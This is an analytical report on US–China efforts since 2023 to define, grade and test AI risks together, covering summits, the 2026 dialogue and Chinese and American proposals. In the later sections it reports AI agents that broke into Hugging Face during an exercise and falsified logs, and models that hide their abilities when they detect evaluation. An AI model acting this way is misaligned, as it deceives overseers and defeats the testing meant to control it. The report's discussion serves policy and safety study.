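# US–China cooperation on classifying and assessing AI risks across borders

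## What a shared risk classification is, and how Washington and Beijing came to discuss one

A shared risk classification is a scheme that two or more governments use to name the dangers of a technology, grade their severity, and decide when a case has reached a given grade. Nuclear regulators have had one since 1990, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from anomalies at level one to major accidents at level seven. The United States and China have no such scheme for artificial intelligence, although most developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) work in one of the two countries.

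Since 2024, scholars and officials in the United States and China have proposed that the two countries describe, grade and test the dangers of advanced AI in ways both could accept. Some want a common scheme that any country could adopt. Others want the two governments to compare test methods but grade risks separately. Critics in both capitals doubt that even comparing test methods is wise. In September 2026 the governments opened a dialogue on AI risks and agreed to create a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. No common classification is publicly known, but officials using the channel would probably need parts of one, because they would need some idea of which incidents count as serious.

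### Five things that go by one name

People who call for common "risk levels" may mean a list of dangers, a scale, a cut-off, a testing procedure or a promise to act. Two governments could agree on any one of these and still disagree on the rest. The differences are easiest to see with a single example, a model that can break into computer networks.

A *risk taxonomy* is a list of AI risks sorted into categories. A taxonomy sorted by area of harm would put the network-breaking model under cyberattack. One sorted by cause would put it under misuse when a criminal directs it, and under loss of control when it acts outside what its operators intend and they cannot readily stop it. Neither way of sorting shows how severe the danger is. The cyberattack category, for example, covers both a model that drafts clumsy phishing emails and one that could shut down a power grid.

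A *risk level* is a grade of severity, such as "high" or "critical". It can apply to a model, a use of the model or an event, and the three grades can differ. For example, a regulator might rate a model that can break into networks "high" because of its capabilities, even before anyone has misused it. A company that uses the model to find weak points in its own systems is putting it to a low-risk use, while a break-in that closes a hospital is a critical event. Two officials who both say "high" may therefore be grading different things, and an agreement that doesn't specify what is being graded would leave that confusion in place.

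The *threshold* is the test result or observed fact at which a model or event moves to a higher level. Suppose one country's testers build twenty imitation company networks and rate a model "high" if it takes full control of at least ten without human help. If the other country sets the cut-off at fifteen, a model that takes control of twelve is "high" in one country and "moderate" in the other, even though both use the same taxonomy and grade names. For events, the threshold would be something officials can observe, such as the number of organisations hit or the hours a hospital spends offline. A *red line* marks a capability or use that the parties agree to rule out altogether.

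Agreeing on a number settles little without a common *assessment*, the whole process of judging a risk. An assessment includes a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do whether or not it would do so in normal use, as well as evidence about safeguards and a judgement of likelihood and harm. The evaluation score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability. A team that switches off the model's refusals and gives it hacking tools and a large amount of computing power might see it take twelve of the twenty networks, while a team that tests the public version might see it take two, and both would be reporting honestly. The danger also depends on who can use the model and under what conditions. A model that takes twelve networks but runs only under supervision at a few vetted security firms may be less dangerous than one that takes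 eight and that anybody can download.

Timing is another difficulty. At a forum in Hong Kong in late 2026, Xue Lan, dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, warned that frontier developers may not foresee when a model will cross its limits, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. If he is right, an assessment before release can miss a crossing that becomes visible only in use, so a scheme that grades models would need a way to regrade them.

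A *response* is what people do about the result. The developer of the network-breaking model could delay its release, restrict it to defenders or add safeguards, and a government could order software repairs or call a foreign counterpart. The grade alone doesn't determine the response, because given the same "high", one government might forbid release while the other rushed the model to its own security agencies. Governments can also respond without any classification, as when one warns another about an attack in progress. Negotiators who have agreed on levels still have to work out how to respond to them, which may well be harder.

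### What makes a risk cross a border

A risk is cross-border when the harm, the model or the actor crosses a border. In the running example, the harm crosses when malicious code released in one country's hospitals spreads to another's. The model crosses when its developer sells online access to customers abroad or publishes it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can obtain, run and alter. Once copies are on foreign machines, the government of the country where the model was built has no practical way to recall them. The actor crosses when a criminal group uses a foreign company's model or attacks a foreign target.

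A single case can involve all of these. A gang in a third country could rent an American model and use it to rob a Chinese bank. The bank would hold the logs of the intrusion, the American developer would hold the test records and account data, and only the third country's police could make arrests. No government would have enough information to assess the event alone. This is the clearest practical reason for common terms, though the parties might still not want to share what they hold.

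Many AI risks affect only the country where they arise. If a provincial bank's software unfairly rejects loan applicants, that is a matter for the country's own regulators, and foreign governments have no obvious need to grade the risk. A cross-border classification could therefore be much narrower than the national schemes used alongside it.

### From Bletchley to Busan, 2023–2025

The official record starts with the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union issued on 1 November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The signatories singled out frontier models, named cybersecurity and biotechnology among the fields that worried them most, and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. They left each country to grade risks on its own scale, writing that governments could make "classifications and categorisations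 of risk based on national circumstances". They therefore had the beginning of a shared taxonomy, but without levels, thresholds or tests.

Two weeks later, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and a foreign ministry official responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese side. US participants in the closed meeting said they wanted to discuss the technology's risks, but the Chinese side turned to export controls, meaning American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. The Chinese foreign ministry's summary partly supports this account, because it records a protest against American restrictions on China in AI. The delegations issued no joint text and did not hold a second round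 while Biden was in office.

Biden and Xi did reach one specific understanding when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting. In the terms above, this is a red line on a use. The presidents didn't need a taxonomy or scale to draw it, and they offered no way to check whether the other side kept to it. It shows that the two governments can agree on a narrow prohibition, which is a smaller step than agreeing on how to measure a model.

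Under President Donald Trump, AI safety at first had little place in the relationship. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 to settle a trade truce. In China's account, Xi listed artificial intelligence as a possible field of cooperation, alongside telecom fraud and infectious disease, while the White House fact sheet covered matters such as tariffs, soybeans and rare earths. Busan mattered to the later AI talks mainly because it led to plans for more meetings between the two leaders. The following month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they might meet as many as four times in 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year*, 2025). He added that the countries were "always going to be rivals".

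### The talks of 2026

The subject came up again in the spring of 2026, after the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable of finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held it back from general release. At the Beijing summit in May, Bessent announced that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety. In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he said the two sides could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was "in the lead". By that reasoning, American willingness to talk could fade if China caught up.

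Substantive talks did not begin until 20 September, when Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng met in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent called the meeting successful and told reporters that it had focused on trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). The state news agency Xinhua used the usual diplomatic wording, describing the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive in a report carried by China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

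China's commerce ministry was more specific four days later. Its spokesperson said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, during the eighth round of those consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese text in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* names He and Bessent as the leads for their sides. "First" here means first within the trade mechanism, so the statement doesn't conflict with the earlier Geneva talks. The ministry also reported several points of consensus on trade matters, such as reciprocal tariff cuts and the planned trade and investment councils, but on AI it reported only that the dialogue had taken place.

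Diplomats and security officials conducted the Geneva talks, but the officials who negotiate tariffs now run the AI dialogue. This arrangement gives the dialogue regular meetings and lead officials with direct access to both presidents. It may also make the dialogue dependent on the trade truce, and it means AI risks are discussed alongside the commercial grievances that intruded on the talks in 2024.

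Xi reached Washington at the end of that week, and the summit produced two results that all later discussion builds on. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House announcement of a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, described its purpose as exchanging views on the technology's risks and benefits. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese version is close in substance. A photograph caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, says the two countries agreed to establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a China–US AI dialogue on risks and benefits.

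The two governments use different terms. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general, although researchers normally reserve it for systems far more capable than people. By the American account, Trump and Xi agreed to use it. Beijing's statement of 26 September instead uses "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Reuters reported that the Chinese government had said it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence", a response that politely avoided adopting the term. As long as American officials treat SI and AI as synonyms, the difference is stylistic. It would become a practical problem if the two sides drew up a list of reportable incidents, because a failure in an ordinary customer-service program is clearly an AI incident, but it is doubtful whether it is a super-intelligence one.

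It is also unclear how severe an incident must be. Bessent has spoken of "serious" incidents, while the Caixin caption has no such qualifier. Both are short paraphrases for newspaper readers, so not much can be read into their wording. Neither government has published a definition of an AI incident that would settle the matter, and nothing in the reported wording commits them to a common taxonomy, scale or threshold. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

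Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, and the Treasury released the text. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he presented the dialogue together with a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, as part of a policy to "de-risk, not to decouple". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the passage most relevant to classification, in which he said the United States expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before those models are released, and to compare ways of keeping people in charge of the technology. He wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems, and warned his audience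 to "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

This is an offer to compare assessments, and it goes further than anything the governments are reported to have agreed in September. But the quoted remarks don't propose that the two sides grade the results on one scale. American and Chinese testers could explain to each other how they test the network-breaking model on simulated networks and still use different definitions of "high" risk.

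On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The main AI result became public only afterwards and only through Bessent, who told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone's choice of a single target is a military decision but not a major operation, so the two versions would permit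 quite different weapons.

The written statements released after the talks don't settle which he meant, because none of them included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* found no specific limits on military systems in the Chinese foreign ministry's report of the meeting, and asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation or a person must confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

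Beijing's public statements are consistent with Bessent's account but do not confirm it. The 2024 Lima statement is better evidence of agreement because both governments put it in writing, although it covers only nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that he agreed with the principle. He said that unless someone defines which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The presidents may have agreed on a red line, but nobody outside the meeting knows what it prohibits.

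No known news report in English or Chinese confirms that the dialogue's next round took place or gives a result. The Taiwanese newspaper article *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, carried by UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed the round for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade consultation mechanism. No other report appears to give that date. On 24 November, the Caixin caption still said only that the round was set for November. In early December The Free Press Journal, drawing on the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. A delay would not necessarily be a breach, since UDN's article says the two sides promised a round in the fourth quarter, which leaves them until the end of December.

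Trump and Xi expect to meet again that month at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, recommended that the two governments start by aligning their definitions of an AI accident and deciding which accidents they must report.

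## The case for a common classification open to all countries

Gong Ke's advice to start with the definition of an accident is a cautious version of a broader idea. Since the spring of 2026, several Chinese scholars have argued that China and the United States should classify AI risks together, and some of them want the result to suit other countries as well. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), made the broadest statement of this idea in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), published on 13 May, the day Trump's state visit to Beijing began. The essay proposes that the two countries begin with cross-border risks and promote ways of grading, classifying and assessing them that would be "acceptable to a broader range of countries", while exploring possible responses together.

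That sentence covers a taxonomy, levels, assessment and response. Sun does not propose specific levels or thresholds, so his essay is an agenda for negotiators and not yet a draft scheme.

The technical risks he lists are loss of control over advanced systems, the limited interpretability of large models (the difficulty of tracing why a model produces a given answer), and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The risks he lists from AI's applications are biosecurity risks, the help that AI could give to terrorist organisations and other non-state actors, and the damage that deepfakes do to social trust. He writes that all of these risks cross national boundaries and that no country can deal with them effectively alone.

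This argument is more convincing for some items than for others. A pathogen made with a model's help would spread across borders, but a chatbot that invents a court ruling for an American lawyer harms nobody in China. Limited interpretability might cause testers to miss a danger, but it is hardly a danger itself. The list also has no separate entry for cyberattack, the risk that had revived official interest in talks that spring. Negotiators would have to remove some items and add others before they could grade anything.

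Sun's more original point is that a focus on risk could change how the two countries see each other, from "technological competitors" to "co-risk bearers". They would still compete, but if an engineered virus threatened both, each would have a reason to share what it knows to protect itself, even without goodwill. Sun says only that this change of view "could" help them find practical areas for cooperation, and he gives no example where it has.

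For military AI, he wants the two governments to build on the 2024 understanding that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons, and to ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt it too. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he considers it crucial to find red lines that both sides can accept. His proposal combines graded levels for civilian risks with fixed prohibitions in the nuclear field.

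Sun had asked for less in October 2024, in *Aiding one and all*, a China Daily article he wrote with his Tsinghua colleague Sun Yuhan. Sun and Sun (2024) wanted the governments to discuss setting up departments to detect AI risks and accidents, and to encourage laboratories and companies to share their experience of detection and prevention. They favoured common ethical standards but did not propose a common scale of risk, so each country would have kept its own way of judging what it detected.

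Sun also changed his view of other countries' role. In 2024 he described developing countries as recipients of training, computing resources and infrastructure. In 2026 he treats their acceptance as one of the conditions a classification has to meet. He doesn't explain why he changed his mind or describe how those countries would take part in the drafting.

### Liu Chong's common vocabulary

A second proposal came from Liu Chong, who directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing research institute closer to the Chinese state. He has also followed arms control, and Thomas covered his views on it in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, an issue of the newsletter Sinification. The South China Morning Post brought Liu's AI proposal to foreign readers on 30 September 2026, days after the Washington summit.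 Choi Heon-kyu relayed it for the South Korean news agency Newspim in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, which described CICIR as linked to China's Ministry of State Security.

That reported tie makes the proposal more interesting as a sign of what Chinese security officials might tolerate, but it does not make the proposal government policy. The tie also gives American officials a reason to be wary of the proposal's source.

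Liu argues that AI is developing too fast for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. He wants a dynamic system, in which the level of response rises or falls as the risk changes, instead of abstract red lines. He thinks it is too early for comprehensive rules, and that the US and China should first reach a common understanding of new risks and build trust from there. They would need terms and criteria that governments, companies and researchers on both sides understand in the same way, but they would not have to adopt the same industrial policy or share core technology or model parameters.

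In Choi's account, he gives three examples of what the two sides should agree on: how much independent action by an AI system amounts to dangerous autonomy, which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident, and when developers should slow or stop training because the risk has grown.

The first question is about a threshold on a model's behaviour, the second is about the definition of an event, and the third is about committing developers to a response. An agreement on the third would be much more demanding than a glossary, because it would set out when a company must give up an advantage. Liu calls all three a common language, which makes the third sound easier than it is.

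He also wants closer supervision of frontier companies, so that a few leading firms don't set the direction of AI governance by themselves. He says American companies should lead in disclosing information about risks because many of the most advanced American models are closed. He has a point, since outsiders can run their own tests on an open-weight Chinese model. But the published parameters don't reveal what the developer found in its internal testing, and a scheme that asked mainly American firms for disclosure would get little support in Washington.

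One part of Liu's proposal extends beyond the United States and China. He thinks mature safety techniques with broad uses should become public goods, available internationally for defence. A country without a frontier developer could then get practical protection even if it had little say over the grades.

### Who else holds the view

A broader and looser proposal came between these two. Xiao Junyong (2026), a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, published it in the state magazine *Beijing Review* shortly after the May summit. His article, *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, called for joint approaches to risk classification, safety assessment and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also called for clearer safety thresholds for high-risk applications and for mutual recognition of standards, under which each country would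 accept products or procedures that meet the other's standards.

Xiao Junyong starts from systems "with substantial social impact", so he would classify uses of AI at least as much as models. His agenda includes deepfake rules, content labelling, ethical review and the protection of minors, and he believes lawmakers in the two countries have broadly similar concerns about these issues. That may help persuade readers that common ground exists. But each country can settle many of these issues at home, and adding them would make a bilateral classification larger without making it more useful to officials handling a cross-border emergency.

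Unofficial talks have done some early work on vocabulary. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, have run a Track II dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. According to the introduction to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), the dialogue has held 14 rounds, and each side has released three research reports on AI terminology. Experts from the two countries can evidently work on definitions through years of bad relations, but parallel reports from two institutes fall short of a glossary adopted by both governments.

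An English-language article from CISS recommends borrowing the three groups in the International AI Safety Report instead of writing a new taxonomy: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. More than 100 experts wrote that report under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its groups come from outside the bilateral relationship, so neither government would have to accept a list the other had written. The groups are very broad, though, and negotiators would still have to grade severity within each one.

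Some Americans have made parts of the same case. The closest to Sun's version is *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, a plan by Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism. The two governments would meet every quarter, preferably in Switzerland, with working groups active in between. Their tasks would include "shared terminology and measurement", limited bilateral understandings and, eventually, extending norms that had worked between the two countries to others. Sun, by contrast, wants frameworks that a broader group can accept from the start. Bishop says that he wrote the plan with an AI model, Astra, and that he doubts the politics will allow it.

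Others in the United States ask for common definitions or a common understanding. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the September talks establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. Before the May summit, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advised the two governments to lay the groundwork for a common understanding of AI instead of negotiating specific outcomes.

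The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank whose staff had held preparatory meetings in Shanghai and Beijing, appealed more directly to national interest. Its *Ahead of Beijing* argued that if Americans stay away, the risk remains and American voices are missing "when the frameworks are being built". Even someone who distrusts China has a reason to join the work on this argument, provided that the frameworks will be built anyway.

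The idea therefore does not come only from China, although all the proposals that mention graded levels do. Advocates from the countries that are supposed to join later are much harder to find. This is a weakness, because the scheme is promoted as one that those countries could accept.

### How the argument runs

None of these authors sets the argument out in full, but their texts supply most of a chain with four links:

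1. Some AI risks would harm both countries, whichever of them was the source.
2. To manage those risks, the two sides need words that mean the same thing to both.
3. With common words they can agree on common levels of severity.
4. With common levels they can coordinate their responses.

Sun, Xiao Qian, Bishop and the Institute for Security and Technology argue hardest that neither the US nor China can protect itself alone. Chinese leaders have said related things. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that wants governments to coordinate on AI, quotes Xi calling for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for a "consensus-based global governance framework" with early warning and emergency response. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post by jacquesthibs on the forum LessWrong, notes that Trump, who had been reluctant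 about guardrails in September, said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi had agreed to do some "joint guardrails".

But the two governments may not fear the same things most. In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published a detailed essay on AI's dangers. He put "public-opinion wars" and "cognitive warfare" by hostile forces at the top, according to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Thorbecke, in *AI armageddon looks different from China*, pointed out that Chen's essay did not mention human extinction. Two months later the Communist Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers may take it as the journal's own view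 and not a change of policy.

China and the United States may both use the word "deepfakes" but have different harms in mind. Sun lists deepfakes as a threat to social trust, and many Americans would agree, thinking of fraud or fake election videos. Chen is concerned about political rumours and content that stirs up social divisions. If both governments adopted "deepfakes" as a category and graded events by their effect on social stability, Beijing might give a "high" rating to a satirical video that an American official would regard as protected speech. Cyberattacks are a safer starting point, because Chen names them too and either system would recognise the loss of a hospital's records as a harm.

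The case for shared terms is strongest in a crisis. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, argues in the June volume by Xiao and colleagues that governments may increasingly mistake a system's failure for hostile intent, because it will become harder to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity. If such agents had entered a Chinese hospital's network, its staff would have seen an intrusion from American systems and an attempt to conceal it, just as they would in a deliberate attack.

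An agreed category for AI systems acting outside their operators' intentions would let an American official quickly say what the US government thought had happened. Shared terms would reduce honest misunderstanding, but they would not prove that the official was telling the truth.

The third step has much less argument to support it. Sun and Xiao Junyong treat levels as a natural continuation of a shared list, and Liu hopes that understanding will build trust over time. Qi Haotian of Peking University gives a reason both to want common levels and to expect trouble. His *超越二元论* (2025) describes AI relations between countries by how high a risk is and how readily people can identify it. He argues that when the parties perceive the level differently, their willingness to cooperate and their safety measures become lopsided, and friction grows more likely.

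A common scale would ease that problem if the parties could agree on the grades, but they may see the risks differently because their interests differ. For example, Chinese companies are seeking worldwide adoption for their open models, so Beijing has more to lose than Washington from a rule that automatically moves an open-weight model up a level, and clearer wording wouldn't change that. The two sides might agree sooner on risks with high identifiability, Qi's second property. He associates high identifiability with technical problems and low identifiability with complex interactions and long-term, indirect effects. On that basis, they would do better to start with a defined technical failure than with the slow loss of social trust on Sun's list.

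Sun and Liu offer mostly hope for the fourth step. Sun wants the countries to explore responses together, and Liu includes responses in his scheme, but neither shows that two governments that assign a risk the same grade would then act alike. Dong Ting, another member of the CISS project, had already noticed that agreement about danger settles little. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) wrote that apparent consensus among scientists and policymakers "masks a profound paradox", since repeated conferences had identified shared risks.

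Companies can also cooperate on a serious danger without their governments agreeing on risk levels. In September 2026 the Californian security company Calif showed that AI tools could help create a bug that took over accounts on WeChat, the app on which much of Chinese daily life depends. Calif told Tencent, WeChat's owner, and engineers fixed the flaw quickly, according to Thorbecke. But the companies had a specific flaw to repair, and Tencent had every reason to repair it. Governments arguing over whether a new model is too dangerous to release would have neither advantage.

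Samm Sacks, of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, would be content with the first step for now. She told the Associated Press in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, and that Trump and Xi only needed to "create political space" by acknowledging risks to both countries. But an acknowledgement alone gives officials nothing to apply when an incident occurs.

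The case for opening the scheme to all countries also assumes that other governments would find its categories and grades worth adopting. Sun insists that he does not want a "G2", and argues that no framework can work without both China and the United States. Even if he is right, the need for their participation gives a third country no particular reason to accept what they write.

### Moving levels or fixed lines

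Liu has good reason to prefer a moving scheme over red lines. Suppose the two countries rate a model "high" if it takes control of ten of the twenty imitation company networks in the earlier example. Within a few years every new model might take all twenty, and the grade would no longer separate ordinary products from exceptional ones. The danger can also fall while the score stays the same, if hospitals and banks repair the flaws that the test imitates. A moving scheme would let both countries replace the test and lower the response instead of keeping a fixed line that has become outdated.

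Risk levels that can be revised also suit parties who disagree about how AI will develop. *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, published by Asialink, an Australian centre for engagement with Asia, gives this disagreement as one reason nuclear arms control is an imperfect model for AI. Some people expect an ordinary technology that societies will take decades to absorb, and others expect superintelligence within a few years. Negotiators with such different expectations would struggle to agree on a permanent threshold. They might more easily agree to tighten controls by one step if a certain result appears and to relax them if a safeguard proves effective, since neither side has to accept the other's forecast first.

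The drawback is a loss of clarity, which would do the most harm in the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A duty officer needs to know quickly whether an event meets that threshold. If the threshold has recently changed, or if the two governments are using different editions of the scheme, one may expect a notification that the other doesn't believe it has to give.

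Someone must also have the power to change a moving scheme. If each government can change a level alone, it will be tempted to do so when one of its own companies is about to cross it, and the two countries will soon be using different levels. If both must agree, either can block a change, and an outdated level stays in force. Other countries would also object that two governments could change what the scheme means after they had joined. Fixed lines are easier to defend in this respect, because a government that breaks one has to deny the facts or admit the breach. Under a moving scheme, it can claim that its assessment of the risk has changed.

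Some of Liu's examples need more frequent revision than others. It makes sense to revise the threshold for dangerous autonomy regularly, because it depends on what models can do and how well their operators can supervise them. The definition of a reportable incident can stay the same for longer. An AI-driven attack that accidentally shuts down a hospital, an example Kyle Chan of Brookings gave VOA, is serious whichever model caused it. The nuclear event scale grades events rather than reactors, which is partly why it can keep the same seven levels as reactor designs change.

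The point at which training must slow or stop is the hardest of the three. If this trigger is fixed in advance, developers can plan for it and rivals can hold them to it. But it would rest on capability tests, which quickly become outdated. The two governments could keep a trigger in force for a set period, say a year, and change it only by joint decision at the end. That would sacrifice some of Liu's flexibility, but it would prevent a government from moving the trigger just as its own company reached it.

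## The case for exchanging test methods without a common scale

Another group of writers, most of them in the United States, would leave commitments such as a trigger for stopping training out of the talks for now. They want experts from the two countries to show each other how they test models, attack them to find weaknesses, and fix what they find. Each government would grade the results on its own scale, and neither would be obliged to do anything in return.

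MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, made the fullest case for exchanging test methods without a common scale in July, two months after the Beijing summit. They propose regular meetings between technical specialists from the main government agencies to share information, plans and research on assessing and reducing the risks of models. They think two other American proposals are too ambitious for the next phase. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. Triolo wanted the two governments to define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and the theft of models.

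Their alternative is what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, calls "parallel" action. Each side tests models and adds safeguards because it thinks doing so is wise, and neither makes this conditional on concessions from the other. MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 Lima understanding on nuclear weapons as an example. They say the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each government already wanted humans to keep control of the weapons. If so, neither side had to give anything up, which helps explain why they could agree but makes the understanding a poor guide to cases in which one side would rather not restrain itself.

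### What the experts would exchange

MacCarthy and Schonander suggest starting with three dangers: help with cyberattacks; help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; and unreliable output, such as defective code or mistaken advice, that could cause a catastrophe in critical infrastructure. They present this list as an agenda, but it is also a small taxonomy. They don't want the governments to aim for "even shared norms", but do want a common understanding of which risks are on the list. They therefore disagree with Sun and Liu more about levels and thresholds than about naming dangers.

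For the model that breaks into networks, Chinese testers could explain how they build their imitation company networks, how long they let the model run, and how they rule out a lucky success. The Americans might discover that their own test networks are too easy to break into. Neither team would have to say whether breaking into twelve of twenty networks counts as "high" risk.

Sheehan gave harder examples at a Brookings event in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He mentioned tests for loss of control and tests of models that may behave differently when they recognise they are being evaluated. He also asked how developers can build sandboxes (closed environments for running risky models) that will contain these systems.

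The problem of models that recognise tests is a good reason to work on methods first. A model that hides its hacking skills whenever it detects an evaluation might break into two networks in each country's laboratory tests but fifteen once it is in use. The two governments could then agree on every grade while both underestimating its abilities.

AI tests in both countries are also new, technically complex and mostly unstandardised. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which likewise wants the talks to begin with testing for extreme risks, compares the task with crash-testing cars. Unlike a car, a model changes after release because its developer updates it and users discover new abilities.

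Exchanging methods also carries risks. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the American research institute IAPS, warned that even unofficial talks could spread knowledge of how to build systems with offensive uses, or accidentally reveal what a country can do. The prompts and tools that bring out the network-breaking model's full ability in a test would also help an attacker. Experts may therefore discuss safeguards in detail but elicitation only in outline, which would be a real loss because scores depend so heavily on elicitation.

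According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, some former American officials see a more self-interested benefit in the talks, which they think would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese experts would gain the same kind of insight into the United States. The argument is useful for persuading sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to say less.

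### What stays off the agenda, and why red lines come last

Export controls are the first subject MacCarthy and Schonander would keep out of the safety talks. They argue that people who want tighter limits on chips can still support the talks, and McGuire does both. But they also ask the American side not to use the talks to hold back the capabilities of Chinese models, since that is the purpose of export controls.

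Keeping the AI dialogue separate from trade has become harder since July, because the trade negotiators now run both. Even if the two governments declare the subjects separate, He Lifeng can still raise chips with Bessent during the AI talks.

Open-weight models are different because the two countries have technical work to do on them together. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its developer's protections, and nobody has solved that problem. MacCarthy and Schonander would welcome joint research on it, but they would not ask China to publish fewer models. Chinese companies publish almost all of theirs, so Beijing would see the request as an attempt to weaken its industry. Washington would also be asking China to limit open models while placing no restrictions on them itself. The Trump administration even said in its 2025 AI Action Plan that they have "geostrategic value".

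MacCarthy and Schonander leave Chinese access to American models off the agenda mainly because of American politics. They agree with Triolo, who called giving China access "politically radioactive". Chinese institutions might make good defensive use of Mythos, but Anthropic did not include any in Project Glasswing, through which 150 organisations in 15 countries use the model to strengthen their own systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government ordered limits on foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with safeguards. It later lifted the limits on Fable 5 but restricted the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

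As a result, the Chinese side would be less able to check what it hears. Chinese experts could learn how Americans test Mythos 5 but could not run the test, while Americans can freely test most Chinese models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of the agencies behind the dialogue, reports that Chinese researchers consider access necessary for a meaningful assessment. Officials in Washington can easily take this view as pressure to hand over sensitive technology.

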